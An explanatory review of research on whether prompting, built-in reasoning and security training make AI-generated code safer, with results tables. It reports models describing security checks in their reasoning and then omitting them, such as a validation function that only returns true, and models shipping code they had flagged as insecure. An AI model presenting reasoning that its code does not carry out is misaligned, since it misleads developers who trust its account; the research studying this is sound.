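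Step-by-step prompting originally included worked examples, but researchers studying secure code have rarely used that form. Tony and colleagues found 15 prompting techniques that could suit coding and ruled out nine because they need examples. They argued that developers can't be expected to have secure sample programs ready for every task. Most later teams have also left out examples.

All the step-by-step prompts tested mention security in some way. Tony and colleagues, for example, ask for "secure Python code" and then add "Let's think step by step". The effect of the steps is therefore easiest to see by comparing requests for secure code with and without the step-by-step instruction.

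### From GPT-3 to GPT-4o

Tony and colleagues used LLMSecEval, a set of 150 coding tasks described in plain English, where a naive solution to any task is likely to contain a serious weakness. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote one Python program per task for each prompt. The researchers checked by hand that each program was complete and did the task, gave the model a second try when one failed, and discarded programs that failed again. They scanned the rest with Bandit, a static analyser for Python, and used CodeQL as a second check. On a sample of 315 programs, Bandit's results agreed well with their own inspection.

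The table gives the average number of weaknesses Bandit found per program. In the last row, the model reviewed its first version of each program for security problems and then revised it.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| "Secure" | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| "Secure", step by step | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Review and revise | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

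When the prompt already included the word "secure", also asking for steps made almost no difference for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It seems to have helped GPT-4, whose programs went from 98 weaknesses to 80, but the whole improvement came from one setting in Flask, a Python toolkit for websites. Flask has a debug mode that can let a visitor run code on the server, so developers are supposed to turn it off before the site goes public. Bandit flagged this setting 48 times when the prompt included only "secure" and 26 times when it also asked for steps. The other weaknesses combined rose slightly, from 50 to about 55.

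GPT-4's code had 0.028 weaknesses per line both with and without step-by-step prompting. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in this rate between the two prompts for any of the three models.

Tony and colleagues suggest that step-by-step prompting suits problems like arithmetic, where each step leads to the next. A program's required behaviour can be worked out the same way, but security is a different kind of requirement, and a general phrase in the prompt may not be enough to make the model plan for it. In one of their demonstrations, ChatGPT wrote the whole program during its "steps" and then repeated it as the final answer.

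Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) tried nearly the same wording on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*. They used 202 Python tasks from LLMSecEval and a similar set, SecurityEval, and collected ten programs per task for each prompt. They counted a program as vulnerable only if both the Semgrep and CodeQL scanners found the weakness that the task was likely to provoke.

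| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo, vulnerable | GPT-4o mini, vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 5.97% | 7.65% |
| "Secure" | 6.93% | 4.16% |
| "Secure", step by step | 6.78% | 3.96% |
| Review and revise once | 4.50% | 3.86% |

Chain-of-thought prompting cut GPT-4o mini's vulnerability rate by 48%, but the word "secure" alone cut it by 46%. The steps account for a difference of four programs out of 2,020, and of three for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rates changed by more than that when the researchers reran the original tasks with unchanged prompts.

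Both security prompts seem to have made GPT-3.5 Turbo's code slightly worse. Bruni and colleagues suspect that the model's answers without these prompts looked safe partly because they were incomplete, which would be another case of unfinished code being mistaken for secure code. The team did not test the step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models it studied.

Black and colleagues, who compared kinds of prompt across commercial models in 2024, found that the choice of model mattered most.

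### Having the model check its own program

The technique in the last row of both tables is called recursive criticism and improvement. The user first gets a program with an ordinary prompt. In a second prompt, the user asks the model to find security problems in the program, and in a third, to improve the program based on that criticism. The user can repeat the criticism and improvement steps. Unlike a step-by-step prompt, this technique gives the model finished code to examine and directs it to look for security problems.

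In Tony and colleagues' tests, one cycle cut the number of weaknesses in GPT-4's programs from 109 to 38, compared with a prompt that didn't mention security. Some kinds of weakness nearly disappeared:

| Weakness in GPT-4's code | No mention of security | "Secure", step by step | Review and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug mode left on (CWE-94) | 54 | 26 | 3 |
| Passwords written into the code (CWE-259) | 21 | 23 | 5 |
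| Predictable random numbers (CWE-330) | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| User input in system commands (CWE-78) | 20 | 22 | 20 |

Some of GPT-4's programs contained a password alongside the model's own comment warning against putting passwords in code. The model could evidently identify this problem but corrected it only when asked to review the code, as Khoury and colleagues had seen with ChatGPT. The review did not fix unsafe system commands, however. Either GPT-4 did not detect this problem in its own code or it could not fix it in a way that passed the scan.

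The reviewed programs were also more than twice as long, averaging 40 lines instead of 17. Extra lines lower the number of weaknesses per line, so the published 78% fall in that measure overstates the improvement. Weaknesses per program fell by 65%.

Bruni and colleagues found that stronger models gained more from reviewing their code. One review cycle removed about a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's vulnerabilities, half of GPT-4o mini's and 65% of GPT-4o's. For GPT-4o mini, a second cycle lowered its vulnerability rate from 3.86% to 3.17%, and a third did not lower it further.

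For GPT-4o mini, a single review did only slightly better than the word "secure" (3.86% against 4.16%) on this measure, which covers only the weakness each task was likely to provoke. The gap was larger when the researchers counted everything that either scanner reported. The average was then 1.27 findings per program for the original tasks, 1.10 with the word "secure", 1.11 with both "secure" and steps, and 0.38 after a review. Much of the difference may come from settings like Flask's debug mode, which a scanner can flag in a web program whatever the task.

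The reviews that make code safer may also make it less likely to work. Bruni and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini solve the HumanEval problems. On a single attempt, 86.8% of its programs passed the functional tests before a review and 76.7% afterwards. With ten attempts at each problem, it solved about 95% of them before and 94.5% after, so it could still write working solutions but did so less reliably. The researchers think it may have broken some programs while trying to secure them. They did not investigate this further or measure how many programs still worked on the security tasks. In everyday use, they found the reviews overcautious and wordy, and often had to wait more than ten extra seconds for an answer.

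Neither team tested a review that left out security, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from asking about security problems and how much came from having the model check its code again.

### Leading questions

*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* reports a clearer benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, but it tested a conversation about security. In its example, a user asks for a function that checks a user name and password, then asks how to protect the inputs and how to prevent timing attacks, in which an attacker learns about a secret from how long the program takes to respond. A user has to know about timing attacks to ask about them, so much of the security knowledge in this example comes from the user.

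The experiment tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on 165 Python tasks. Each task came in four versions, from a precise specification to a vague and partly contradictory one, and none mentioned security. The researchers also tried self-review, in which the model acted as a security expert and corrected its first program. The table shows vulnerability rates among programs judged to work, averaged here over the eight categories of weakness for which the paper gives figures.

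| Version of the task | One plain prompt | Series of prompts | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 18.6% | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| Vague and contradictory | 33.8% | 28.9% | 27.2% |

The series of prompts lowered the average by 2 points for precise tasks and by 5 for vague ones. Writing a precise task instead of a vague one lowered it by 15 points, without any security advice. A developer who will only do one of these would do better to describe the program precisely than to ask a series of questions about a vague description.

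The averages also hide increases in the vulnerability rate, which rose in 10 of the 32 combinations of weakness category and task version. With precise tasks, the prompts helped most against weaknesses that involve text from users, such as injection, where the rate fell from 31% to 19%. But mistakes in handling errors and unusual conditions became more common, rising from 23% to 27%. This may be because injection has standard remedies, which a question about unsafe input can prompt a model to apply, while the right way to handle an error depends more on the program.

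An automated review classified programs as vulnerable or not, using a checklist for each weakness. The paper gives functional scores only for all prompt types combined, so they don't show whether the conversations about security also stopped some programs from working.

### Naming the weakness or giving the remedy

Two related papers from May 2026 went further and put security knowledge into the steps. In the earlier experiment, the researchers gave the model a list of weaknesses to avoid, which did not help. In the later one, they told it how to avoid them, and this seems to have helped a great deal.

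In *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models wrote programs for 200 tasks in C, C++, Java and Python. About half the tasks concerned known security weaknesses, and the rest were more ordinary exercises.

The chain-of-thought prompt had five steps: understand the problem, make sure the code would be free of weaknesses, write it securely, review it line by line, and deliver a corrected version. For the "weaknesses-aware" prompt, the model first sorted the task into categories such as cryptography or file handling. The researchers then added the CWE entries for those categories to the second step.

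They scanned the programs with SonarQube, a static analyser, and two engineers reviewed some of its reports. The totals below combine all models and languages, with 4,000 programs per prompt.

| Prompt | Programs with a weakness | Weaknesses found | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 161 | 202 | 123,194 |
| "Secure" | 175 | 241 | 133,314 |
| Security steps | 181 | 228 | 136,284 |
| Security steps and list of weaknesses | 203 | 258 | 147,057 |

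Every prompt meant to make the code safer increased the total number of weaknesses SonarQube found, and the most elaborate prompt increased it the most. Much of the increase is probably because these prompts also produced longer programs. Per thousand lines, the difference was small, with 1.6 weaknesses for the plain task and between 1.7 and 1.8 for the other prompts.

Kharma and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the prompt for any model in any language. Their results make a large improvement unlikely, but the tests could easily have missed a modest effect because a typical comparison involved only about ten flagged programs out of 200.

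The mix of weaknesses changed. In C, the list of weaknesses reduced faulty certificate checks, which are supposed to confirm that a program is connected to the right server, from 35 to 30. But race conditions, in which an attacker can swap a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it, rose from 3 to 13. In Python, the list increased unsafe uses of RSA encryption from 15 to 25. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble using so much added information.

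Kharma, Alkhanafseh and colleagues (2026) replaced the list with instructions in the later experiment, reported in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*. Their "mitigation-aware" prompt combines general rules for secure code, remedies chosen for the task, and a checklist for the programming language. If the task involves encryption, for example, the prompt may name a suitable method and rule out outdated ones.

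They compared it with three simpler prompts on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in C, Java and Python. The models did the same 200 tasks and the 150 from LLMSecEval, writing one program per combination. SonarQube again scanned the programs for weaknesses, and two security researchers checked its findings.

| Prompt | 200 tasks | LLMSecEval | LLMSecEval without Claude's Java code |
|---|---|---|---|
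| Task only | 92 | 73 | 27 |
| "Secure" | 100 | 54 | 26 |
| Security steps | 98 | 34 | 28 |
| Security steps and remedies | 39 | 4 | 2 |

On LLMSecEval, the steps seem to have cut the number of weaknesses from 54 to 34 even without the remedies, but the whole reduction came from Claude's Java programs. Those had 46 weaknesses with the plain task, 28 with the word "secure" added and 6 with the steps. More than half of the 46 were cases of a web program failing to catch an error. Across all the other programs, the total was almost the same with each of these three prompts.

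The remedies changed which encryption methods Claude chose. When it had to encrypt a message with a secret key, its programs for the two simplest prompts often used ECB. This method turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks, which reveals patterns in the message. With the security steps, Claude could still choose CBC, which hides the patterns but doesn't reveal whether somebody has tampered with the message. With the remedies, it consistently chose methods that hide patterns and reveal tampering.

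### Whether the steps did harm in C

Kharma and colleagues conclude from the later experiment that step-by-step reasoning without concrete advice can make code less secure, particularly in C. On the 200 tasks, the C programs had 52 weaknesses when the prompt gave only the task and 67 when it included the security steps. The increase came from GPT-5 and Claude, while Gemini's total stayed at 16.

Most of this increase is probably misleading. At least 13 of the 67 findings concern programs that tried to wipe a password or key from memory after using it. They did this with `memset`, a C function that overwrites memory. The compiler, which turns C code into a runnable program, may remove that step because the overwritten memory is never used again. SonarQube is right to report the mistake, but it reported none for the plain task only because those programs didn't try to wipe anything. A failed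 attempt to erase a password leaves the program about as safe as no attempt. Without these findings, the total would fall from 67 to at most 54, compared with 52 for the plain task.

The researchers point this out when they defend their own prompt, which led to nine such findings. The same allowance should apply to the simpler prompts.

Their explanation of the harm still has some support. They argue that planning leads a model to add operations, which it may carry out unsafely if it isn't told how to do them safely. Race conditions in C rose from 5 with the plain task to 13 with the steps, mostly because Claude's programs more often checked files before opening them. Faulty certificate checks fell from 25 to 18 in the same comparison, so the steps seem to have reduced one kind of mistake while increasing another.

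### How much comes from the steps

The table brings the experiments together. The last column compares each prompt with the plain task unless it names another comparison.

| Study | What the prompt added | Was function tested? | How security was judged | Effect on weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony and colleagues | "Secure" and a step-by-step phrase | Checked by hand | Bandit, with CodeQL as a second opinion | Fewer, but about the same as "secure" alone |
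| Tony and colleagues | A security review and a revision | Checked by hand | Bandit, with CodeQL as a second opinion | Far fewer for GPT-4, somewhat fewer for older models |
| Bruni and colleagues | "Secure" and a step-by-step phrase | No | Semgrep and CodeQL | Fewer for GPT-4o mini, more for GPT-3.5 Turbo; the same as "secure" alone |
| Bruni and colleagues | A security review and a revision | Only on HumanEval, where fewer programs worked | Semgrep and CodeQL | Fewer for all three models |
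| *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* | A series of questions about security | Only programs judged to work counted | Automated review with checklists | Somewhat fewer, with exceptions |
| Kharma and colleagues, earlier experiment | Security steps, with or without a list of weaknesses | No | SonarQube, with some human review | No reliable change, but a different mix |
| Kharma and colleagues, later experiment | Security steps | No | SonarQube, with expert review | Fewer on LLMSecEval, slightly more on the other tasks |
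| Kharma and colleagues, later experiment | Security steps and remedies | No | SonarQube, with expert review | Far fewer |

Four of these studies also tested a prompt that asked for secure code without steps, giving eight comparisons across models and sets of tasks. The step-by-step prompt produced code with fewer weaknesses in all eight, so the steps may help a little. But in six of them, the reduction was between 2% and 7%, which is close to the 4% change Bruni and colleagues found when they ran the same prompt twice.

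The two larger reductions were 17% for GPT-4, which came from Flask's debug mode, and 37% on LLMSecEval in the later Kharma experiment, which came from Claude's Java programs. Without these, the step-by-step versions had slightly more weaknesses. The agreement among eight results is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the studies used the same tasks. In both Kharma experiments, the steps included instructions to think about security, so even a small gain there may come partly from those instructions.

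Adding remedies to the steps had a much larger effect, reducing weaknesses from 98 to 39 (60%) on one set of tasks and from 34 to 4 (88%) on the other. These results suggest that nearly all of the gain comes from the security content.

The size of that gain is less certain. The remedies include avoiding several of the flaws that SonarQube looks for, such as disabled certificate checks and passwords in the code. This is sensible advice, but the prompt and the test overlap heavily, and the code could still be vulnerable to attacks that neither covers. It is also unclear whether remedies work better than a list of weaknesses. The two Kharma experiments suggest that they do, but the models in the later one were about a year newer, and the researchers did not try the old list on them. They also didn't try the remedies without the steps, so it is unclear whether the steps help the model apply the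 advice or are unnecessary.

The choice of model still made a large difference, as Black and colleagues had found. With the plain task, Claude's programs for the 200 tasks had 46 weaknesses and GPT-5's had 22. The remedies helped Claude much more, reducing its total to 14 and GPT-5's to 17.

The biggest gap in this research is the lack of evidence on whether the code works. None of these studies reports how often its step-by-step prompts produce code that is both working and secure, so some of the apparent improvements could come from programs that do less. An April 2026 study of cryptographic code in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, found that chain-of-thought prompting made programs less likely to compile.

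Kabanov's tests for the Weather Report are more encouraging. They measured function and security together, and more answers passed both when the models had to list possible threats before writing any code. Here, too, the models were planning specifically for security. A prompt for general planning may add little, since models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already reason before they answer.

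## Whether built-in reasoning makes code safer

Turning on or increasing a model's built-in reasoning has changed the security of its code only a little, and not always for the better. OpenAI's GPT-5 may be an exception. Training a model to look for security weaknesses as it reasons has worked better than just having it reason for longer.

### GPT-5's lead

In October 2025, Veracode ran its 80 tasks on a new batch of models. GPT-5 mini passed the security scan on 72% of the tasks and GPT-5 on 70%, while earlier models had mostly passed 50% to 60%. GPT-5-chat, which came out on the same day but does not reason before answering, passed 52%. GPT-5 passed about 14 more tasks than GPT-5-chat, which is probably too large a difference to be due to chance.

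Veracode thinks reasoning works like an internal code review, in which the model considers several ways to write the code and rejects the insecure ones before it answers. It advises developers to choose reasoning models where they can. The other scores from the same test suggest that this advice is too general.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Security pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 72% |
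| GPT-5 | Yes | 70% |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | Yes | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 59% |
| o4-mini, high effort | Yes | 59% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open-weight) | Yes | 57% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 55% |
| GPT-5-chat | No | 52% |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini two days apart in April 2025. Only o4-mini reasons before answering, yet the two tied on Veracode's security tests, and o4-mini did no better when set to high reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 also reason, and their scores stayed within the range of earlier models. Anthropic's Claude models passed between 49% and 53% of the tests. They can answer with or without reasoning, and Veracode's list of scores omits which setting was used, so their results are weak evidence on whether reasoning makes code safer.

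Veracode offers two explanations for GPT-5's lead, both about how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI had published GPT-5's results in "capture the flag" contests, where a model attacks deliberately vulnerable software, so it may have trained the model on security material. Or the examples that taught GPT-5 to reason may have included good reasoning about security. Both are guesses, but either would fit the table better than the idea that reasoning on any subject makes code safer. The lead has not grown since then, as GPT-5.5 had a 68% pass rate in summer 2026.

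### One model at several settings

GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat may differ in many ways besides reasoning. Comparing the same model at different reasoning settings removes most of that problem. Patir and colleagues did this for four models on DualGauge's Python tasks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Reasoning | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
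|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 39.7% | 10.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 38.6% | 14.8% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | High | 36.9% | 13.9% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Off | 34.5% | 10.5% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | On | 33.9% | 10.2% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 31.1% | 8.3% | 73% |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 23.0% | 5.5% | 76% |
| Nemotron Super 49B | Off | 19.2% | 4.2% | 78% |
| Nemotron Super 49B | On | 23.5% | 6.1% | 74% |

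GPT-5's working code became safer between minimal and medium effort but no safer at high effort. In Kabanov's tests for the Weather Report, maximum effort likewise added little. Even GPT-5's gain from minimal to medium effort is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for its joint score at medium effort runs from 10.6% to 19.3%. Still, GPT-5 gained the most of the four models, which fits Veracode's result.

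Reasoning made no difference to Claude, and Qwen did worse with it, mostly because fewer of its programs worked. But *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning raised the same Qwen model's score on a harder version of HumanEval from 71.1% to 76.5%. The difference in temperature settings may explain the conflict. Patir and colleagues used 0, at which some reasoning models get stuck repeating the same text, while Huang and colleagues used 0.6.

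The most favourable result outside GPT-5 comes from infrastructure code, the files that tell a cloud provider which servers, storage and networks to set up. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested models on this kind of code. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same tasks in three ways: with a direct answer, with an added instruction to reason step by step, and with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for built-in reasoning. Three scanners counted the insecure settings per resource (for example, a server or a storage area).

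On 60 simple tasks, extended thinking lowered the number of findings by 13.2% compared with direct answers. The step-by-step instruction lowered it by 1.3%, which could easily be chance. On complex tasks, extended thinking lowered it by 14.2%, but only 31 tasks had results for both settings, too few for a firm result. GPT-5 at high effort had 10.2% fewer findings on the simple tasks and 2.0% more on the complex ones, but neither change was significant.

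Shaw concludes that developers should turn on built-in reasoning rather than prompt for step-by-step reasoning. However, Claude hardly used its extended thinking. On a simple task, the median was 29 tokens of reasoning, followed by an answer of 886 tokens. That is roughly a sentence or two of reasoning, which leaves little room for a security review. Shaw also ran extended thinking at a temperature of 1.0, as Anthropic's service requires, and the other runs at 0.2, and this difference could explain some or all of the improvement. In addition, 43 of the 60 simple tasks explicitly asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open remote-login port, so many of the findings reflect the request and not a choice by the model.

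### What the model writes before it answers

Some open-weight models return their full reasoning trace, the text they produce before the answer, so researchers can check whether it includes a review of the code. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected traces from six such models on 97 tasks from CWEval and 76 from SecCodeBench, a similar benchmark.

A trace mixes ordinary sentences with code, which the models usually set apart with marker lines. To find the draft of the final program, the researchers picked the marked block that shared the most lines with it. They then recorded how far into the trace that block ended.

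Depending on the model and benchmark, between 52% and 99.8% of the lines in the final answer appeared word for word in the trace, so the answer is often little more than a clean copy of a program the model has already written. The table gives the CWEval results. "Security terms" means that the trace contained a word starting with "secur" or "vulnerab".

| Model | Working programs that were insecure | Point in the trace where the draft ended | Security terms, insecure programs | Security terms, secure programs |
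|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 35.6% | 45% | 22.6% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 34.9% | 81% | 16.7% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 26.1% | 78% | 26.1% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.5% | 76% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.1% | 82% | 23.5% | 28.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 13.2% | 88% | 16.7% | 44.3% |

Only Qwen's drafts clearly came early, although Han and colleagues describe the six models' drafts that way. The other five models finished theirs in the last quarter of the trace. The flaws, however, do appear early. When the researchers ran a scanner over the text as if it were being written, it typically raised its first warning about an insecure program with more than half of the output still to come, so the models had plenty of room to correct the mistake.

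The models sometimes repaired vulnerable drafts without being prompted to, as Veracode's explanation predicts. The scanner also flagged 70 drafts whose final programs were secure, and a manual check found that 45 of those drafts were truly vulnerable. But in 299 other cases, the scanner flagged code during the reasoning and the final program was still insecure. This comparison may slightly understate how often models repair flaws, because the researchers built the scanner's rules from insecure final programs, and such rules may miss flaws that models tend to repair. More than half of the repairs came from DeepSeek, which wrote over 5,000 tokens on average after finishing its draft, while most of the others wrote a few hundred.

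*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) describes a case where reasoning helped Qwen3 8B write a program that has to reject unsafe algorithms. Without reasoning, the model treated every algorithm the program supported as safe. With reasoning, it first spelled out the requirements, then made separate lists of supported and secure algorithms and allowed only the secure ones.

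A mention of security in the reasoning trace is an unreliable sign of secure code. The published percentages for CWEval imply that about 19% of working programs were insecure when the trace contained a security term, and about 28% when it did not. On SecCodeBench, the figures are about 45% and 60%. The mention may not cause the difference, since some tasks make the danger more obvious than others. The word search is also crude, because a model can plan to remove dangerous characters from a user's text without using either search term.

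A model can identify a problem in its reasoning and still fail to handle it in its code, as one of Qwen's traces shows. The task was to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix, so that `example.com` and `shop` would give `shop.example.com`. Qwen's reasoning identified `#` and `?` as characters that would make a prefix invalid, but the check it then drafted rejected only slashes and empty text. Qwen reread the draft, concluded that the check was sufficient and delivered it unchanged.

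An attacker can enter `evil.com#`, which produces this address:

```
https://evil.com#.example.com
```

Software ignores everything after the `#` when it decides which server to contact, so the program sends its request to `evil.com`.

### Promised checks that never reach the code

Small models often describe a check that they then fail to write. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four coding models, each with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, write C++ functions from 166 sections of real requirements documents. Each model had to explain every function in three to six steps before writing it. This explanation was part of the requested answer, so the experiment concerns stated reasoning more than the built-in kind. The models did each task twice, once with a plain prompt and once with one that asked for secure code, input validation and memory safety.

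| | Plain prompt | Security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps about security | 7.1% | 18.1% |
| Functions containing a recognisable check | 22.9% | 39.2% |
| Functions whose reasoning mentions a check but whose code has none | 66.5% | 50.1% |

The last row covers only functions whose reasoning mentions a check. For one of them, the model had to validate a website's HTML. It wrote four steps for parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries that could do this. The function it then wrote contained only comments and `return true`, so it would approve any page.

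The security prompt changed the models' reasoning more than their code. The added talk of security was poorly targeted, rising by 9.8 points for requirements that involved things like passwords or user input and by 11.2 points for the rest. The reasoning steps also became vaguer, with fewer references to particular functions or variables. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that the models add cautious language whenever a prompt tells them to be careful, without working out what could go wrong in the task.

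These models are far weaker than the ones most developers use, and more than a quarter of their functions were empty or placeholders under either prompt. The researchers also detected checks by matching patterns in the text, so they could tell whether a function contained some check, but not whether it was the promised one or would stop an attack. The true share of promised checks missing from the code could be higher or lower than half.

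### Training a model to look for weaknesses

If models reason about security too rarely or too vaguely, one remedy is to train them to do it properly. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, did this with four open-weight reasoning models of 14 to 70 billion weights. Their method has three steps:

1. They took a large public collection of ordinary programming problems and had a language model pick out those whose solutions could contain a known type of weakness. This left 1,327 problems, all in Python.
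2. They gave each problem to a "teacher", the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, with a detailed security prompt. The prompt told it to list the CWE types that might apply, consider whether each one really did, draft the code, and then revise the draft to prevent the weaknesses it had found. They saved the teacher's reasoning and its program.
3. They trained the other models to produce the same reasoning and program from the problem alone, leaving out the security prompt.

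A model trained this way should treat security analysis as a normal part of solving a problem. The researchers illustrate this with a function that puts a user's name into a welcome message on a web page. By default, QwQ 32B, one of the four models, ignored security and left the page open to cross-site scripting. When the prompt asked for secure code, the model's reasoning covered security, but its code only removed spaces from the name, which doesn't prevent the attack. After the training, its reasoning went through the possible weaknesses and identified the right one, and its code neutralised the special characters.

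On CWEval, the training raised the joint score by an average of 9.3 points and the share of working programs that were secure by 23.1 points. QwQ's joint score rose the most, from 48.2% to 62.2%. The training cost less than $100 for a model of this size.

The gains were smaller on BaxBench, where models write whole server programs. The original models could barely do these tasks, so Wang and colleagues first trained them on the format and used the resulting models as the baseline. The security training then raised the secure share of working programs by 23.3 points, but the joint score by only 2.3 points, because few programs worked. QwQ's joint score rose from about 18% to 22%. The training also slightly reduced some models' general coding ability, though adding a security prompt can do that too.

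The models seem to have learned to look for weaknesses, not just to apply a set of fixes. All four improved on CWEval's tasks in other languages, although the training problems were all in Python. QwQ also improved on memory-safety tasks after training only on injection problems, and on injection tasks after training only on memory-safety problems. The size of that last effect is unclear because the published table gives joint scores higher than the secure share of working programs, which is impossible.

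A variation on the second step supports the same interpretation. The researchers tried telling the teacher exactly which weaknesses each problem involved. This prompt worked best of all when given to an untrained model, but it produced much less effective training material than the prompt that made the teacher find the weaknesses itself. A teacher that already has the list can skip the search, so its reasoning doesn't show another model how to find weaknesses.

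### Knowledge, attention or follow-through

A model could write insecure code because it lacks knowledge of the safe method, overlooks security, or identifies the danger but fails to prevent it. The evidence suggests that overlooking security causes most failures under an ordinary prompt, and that failing to prevent identified dangers causes most of those that remain when the prompt mentions security.

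Patir and colleagues argue that missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures, because if it did, more reasoning should have helped. This argument is weak, since a model that has never learned the safe method will not find it just by reasoning longer. Their finding that most failed programs contained an incomplete defence is better evidence, as is a result from SecPI. When untrained QwQ received the detailed security prompt, its joint score on CWEval was only 1.5 points below that of the trained version, so the teacher can't have supplied much knowledge that QwQ lacked. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models returned code they had labelled "HIGHLY insecure" in a comment.

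The strongest evidence about attention comes from a second experiment by Han and colleagues. They took the tasks on which Qwen or Gemma had written at least one insecure program in five attempts and added a prompt saying that the code would run in production under strict security requirements. The prompt also included instructions to reread the draft and fix any weaknesses, without listing specific ones. Across the two models and two benchmarks, the share of answers that worked but were insecure fell from 79–92% to 19–30%. The starting figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers selected tasks that had already produced insecure code, but the drop is far too large to be explained by that selection.

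That left 187 insecure programs, and the researchers read the reasoning trace for each one. In 72% of them, the model had identified the weakness but still wrote insecure code. Sometimes it left out a defence on the grounds that the user had not asked for one or that another part of the system should provide it. Sometimes it wrote an incomplete defence. For example, one program blocked requests to addresses inside the private network but still followed redirects, which an attacker can use to reach those addresses. In the other 28%, the model considered unrelated risks and missed the real one.

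A model that gets a specific warning can usually fix its code. Han and colleagues built a tool that interrupts the reasoning when a scanner finds a flaw, inserts a note naming the flaw and a remedy, and lets the model continue. With the tool, between 73% and 98% of answers both worked and were secure, compared with fewer than 15% on the same tasks without help. Qwen's score fell 20 points when the note left out the remedy, so knowing the remedy matters to some extent.

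These figures show what a model can do with an accurate warning, not what the tool would achieve in practice, because the researchers had tuned the scanner's rules to programs the two models wrote for these same tasks. In a separate check, rules built from half of the tasks caught only 7% of the insecure programs on the other half. With a standard public set of rules, most flaws triggered no warning, and only 28% of Qwen's answers and 23% of Gemma's both worked and were secure.

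It is harder to tell whether closed models fail in the same way. Han and colleagues had to leave out GPT and Gemini because OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning. So nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-5 did well in Veracode's test because it reviews its drafts more carefully or because its first drafts are safer.

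## What asking for security costs in working code

Asking a model for secure code usually reduces the number of its programs that work. The number that both work and are secure mostly holds steady or rises, and it rises more reliably when the prompt includes which weaknesses to look for or how to find them. This is a stricter test of the trade-off than comparing different models, because the model and tasks stay the same and only the security instructions change.

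### Three prompts for the same servers

In each BaxBench task, a model writes a server, which the researchers then test and attack. Vero and colleagues ran the tasks with three prompts. The plain prompt did not mention security, the second added a general security reminder, and the third named the weaknesses likely to arise in that task. The table gives the results for two closed models. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

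| Model and prompt | Functional score | Joint score | Working but insecure | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 56% | 34% | 22% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reminder | 48% | 36% | 12% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named weaknesses | 43% | 38% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 45% | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, reminder | 42% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, named weaknesses | 38% | 30% | 8% | 21% |

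Claude's functional score was 13 points lower with the prompt that named the weaknesses than with the plain prompt, a loss of almost a quarter of its working servers. But its joint score, the share of answers that worked and withstood the attacks, was 4 points higher. The share that worked but were open to attack fell by 17 points.

The value of that trade-off depends on what happens to the broken servers. A developer who notices them and asks for another try loses little from the 13 extra failures and benefits from having 17 fewer insecure servers. GPT-4o's trade-off was even better, with 15 fewer insecure servers and 7 more broken ones.

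The general reminder raised the joint score much less, by 2 points for Claude and 1 for GPT-4o. Of the joint scores the paper prints, only that of Codestral, an open-weight model, fell when the prompt asked for security, and its drop from 14% to 13% is too small to mean much. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may lose less.

### Why a program might stop working

Asking for secure code can lower the functional score for at least three reasons, and the logging function that lets anyone forge an entry illustrates each one.

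The secure program may be harder to write because each added security step is another chance to break the code. Logging needs only one extra line, but a server that handles logins has to protect passwords, check who is making each request and limit what that user can access.

The model may also add an unnecessary or wrong check. When told to be careful, it might make the logging function reject every message that contains an apostrophe, because apostrophes are dangerous in database commands, even though the function doesn't use a database. A user who types "It's late" would then get an error.

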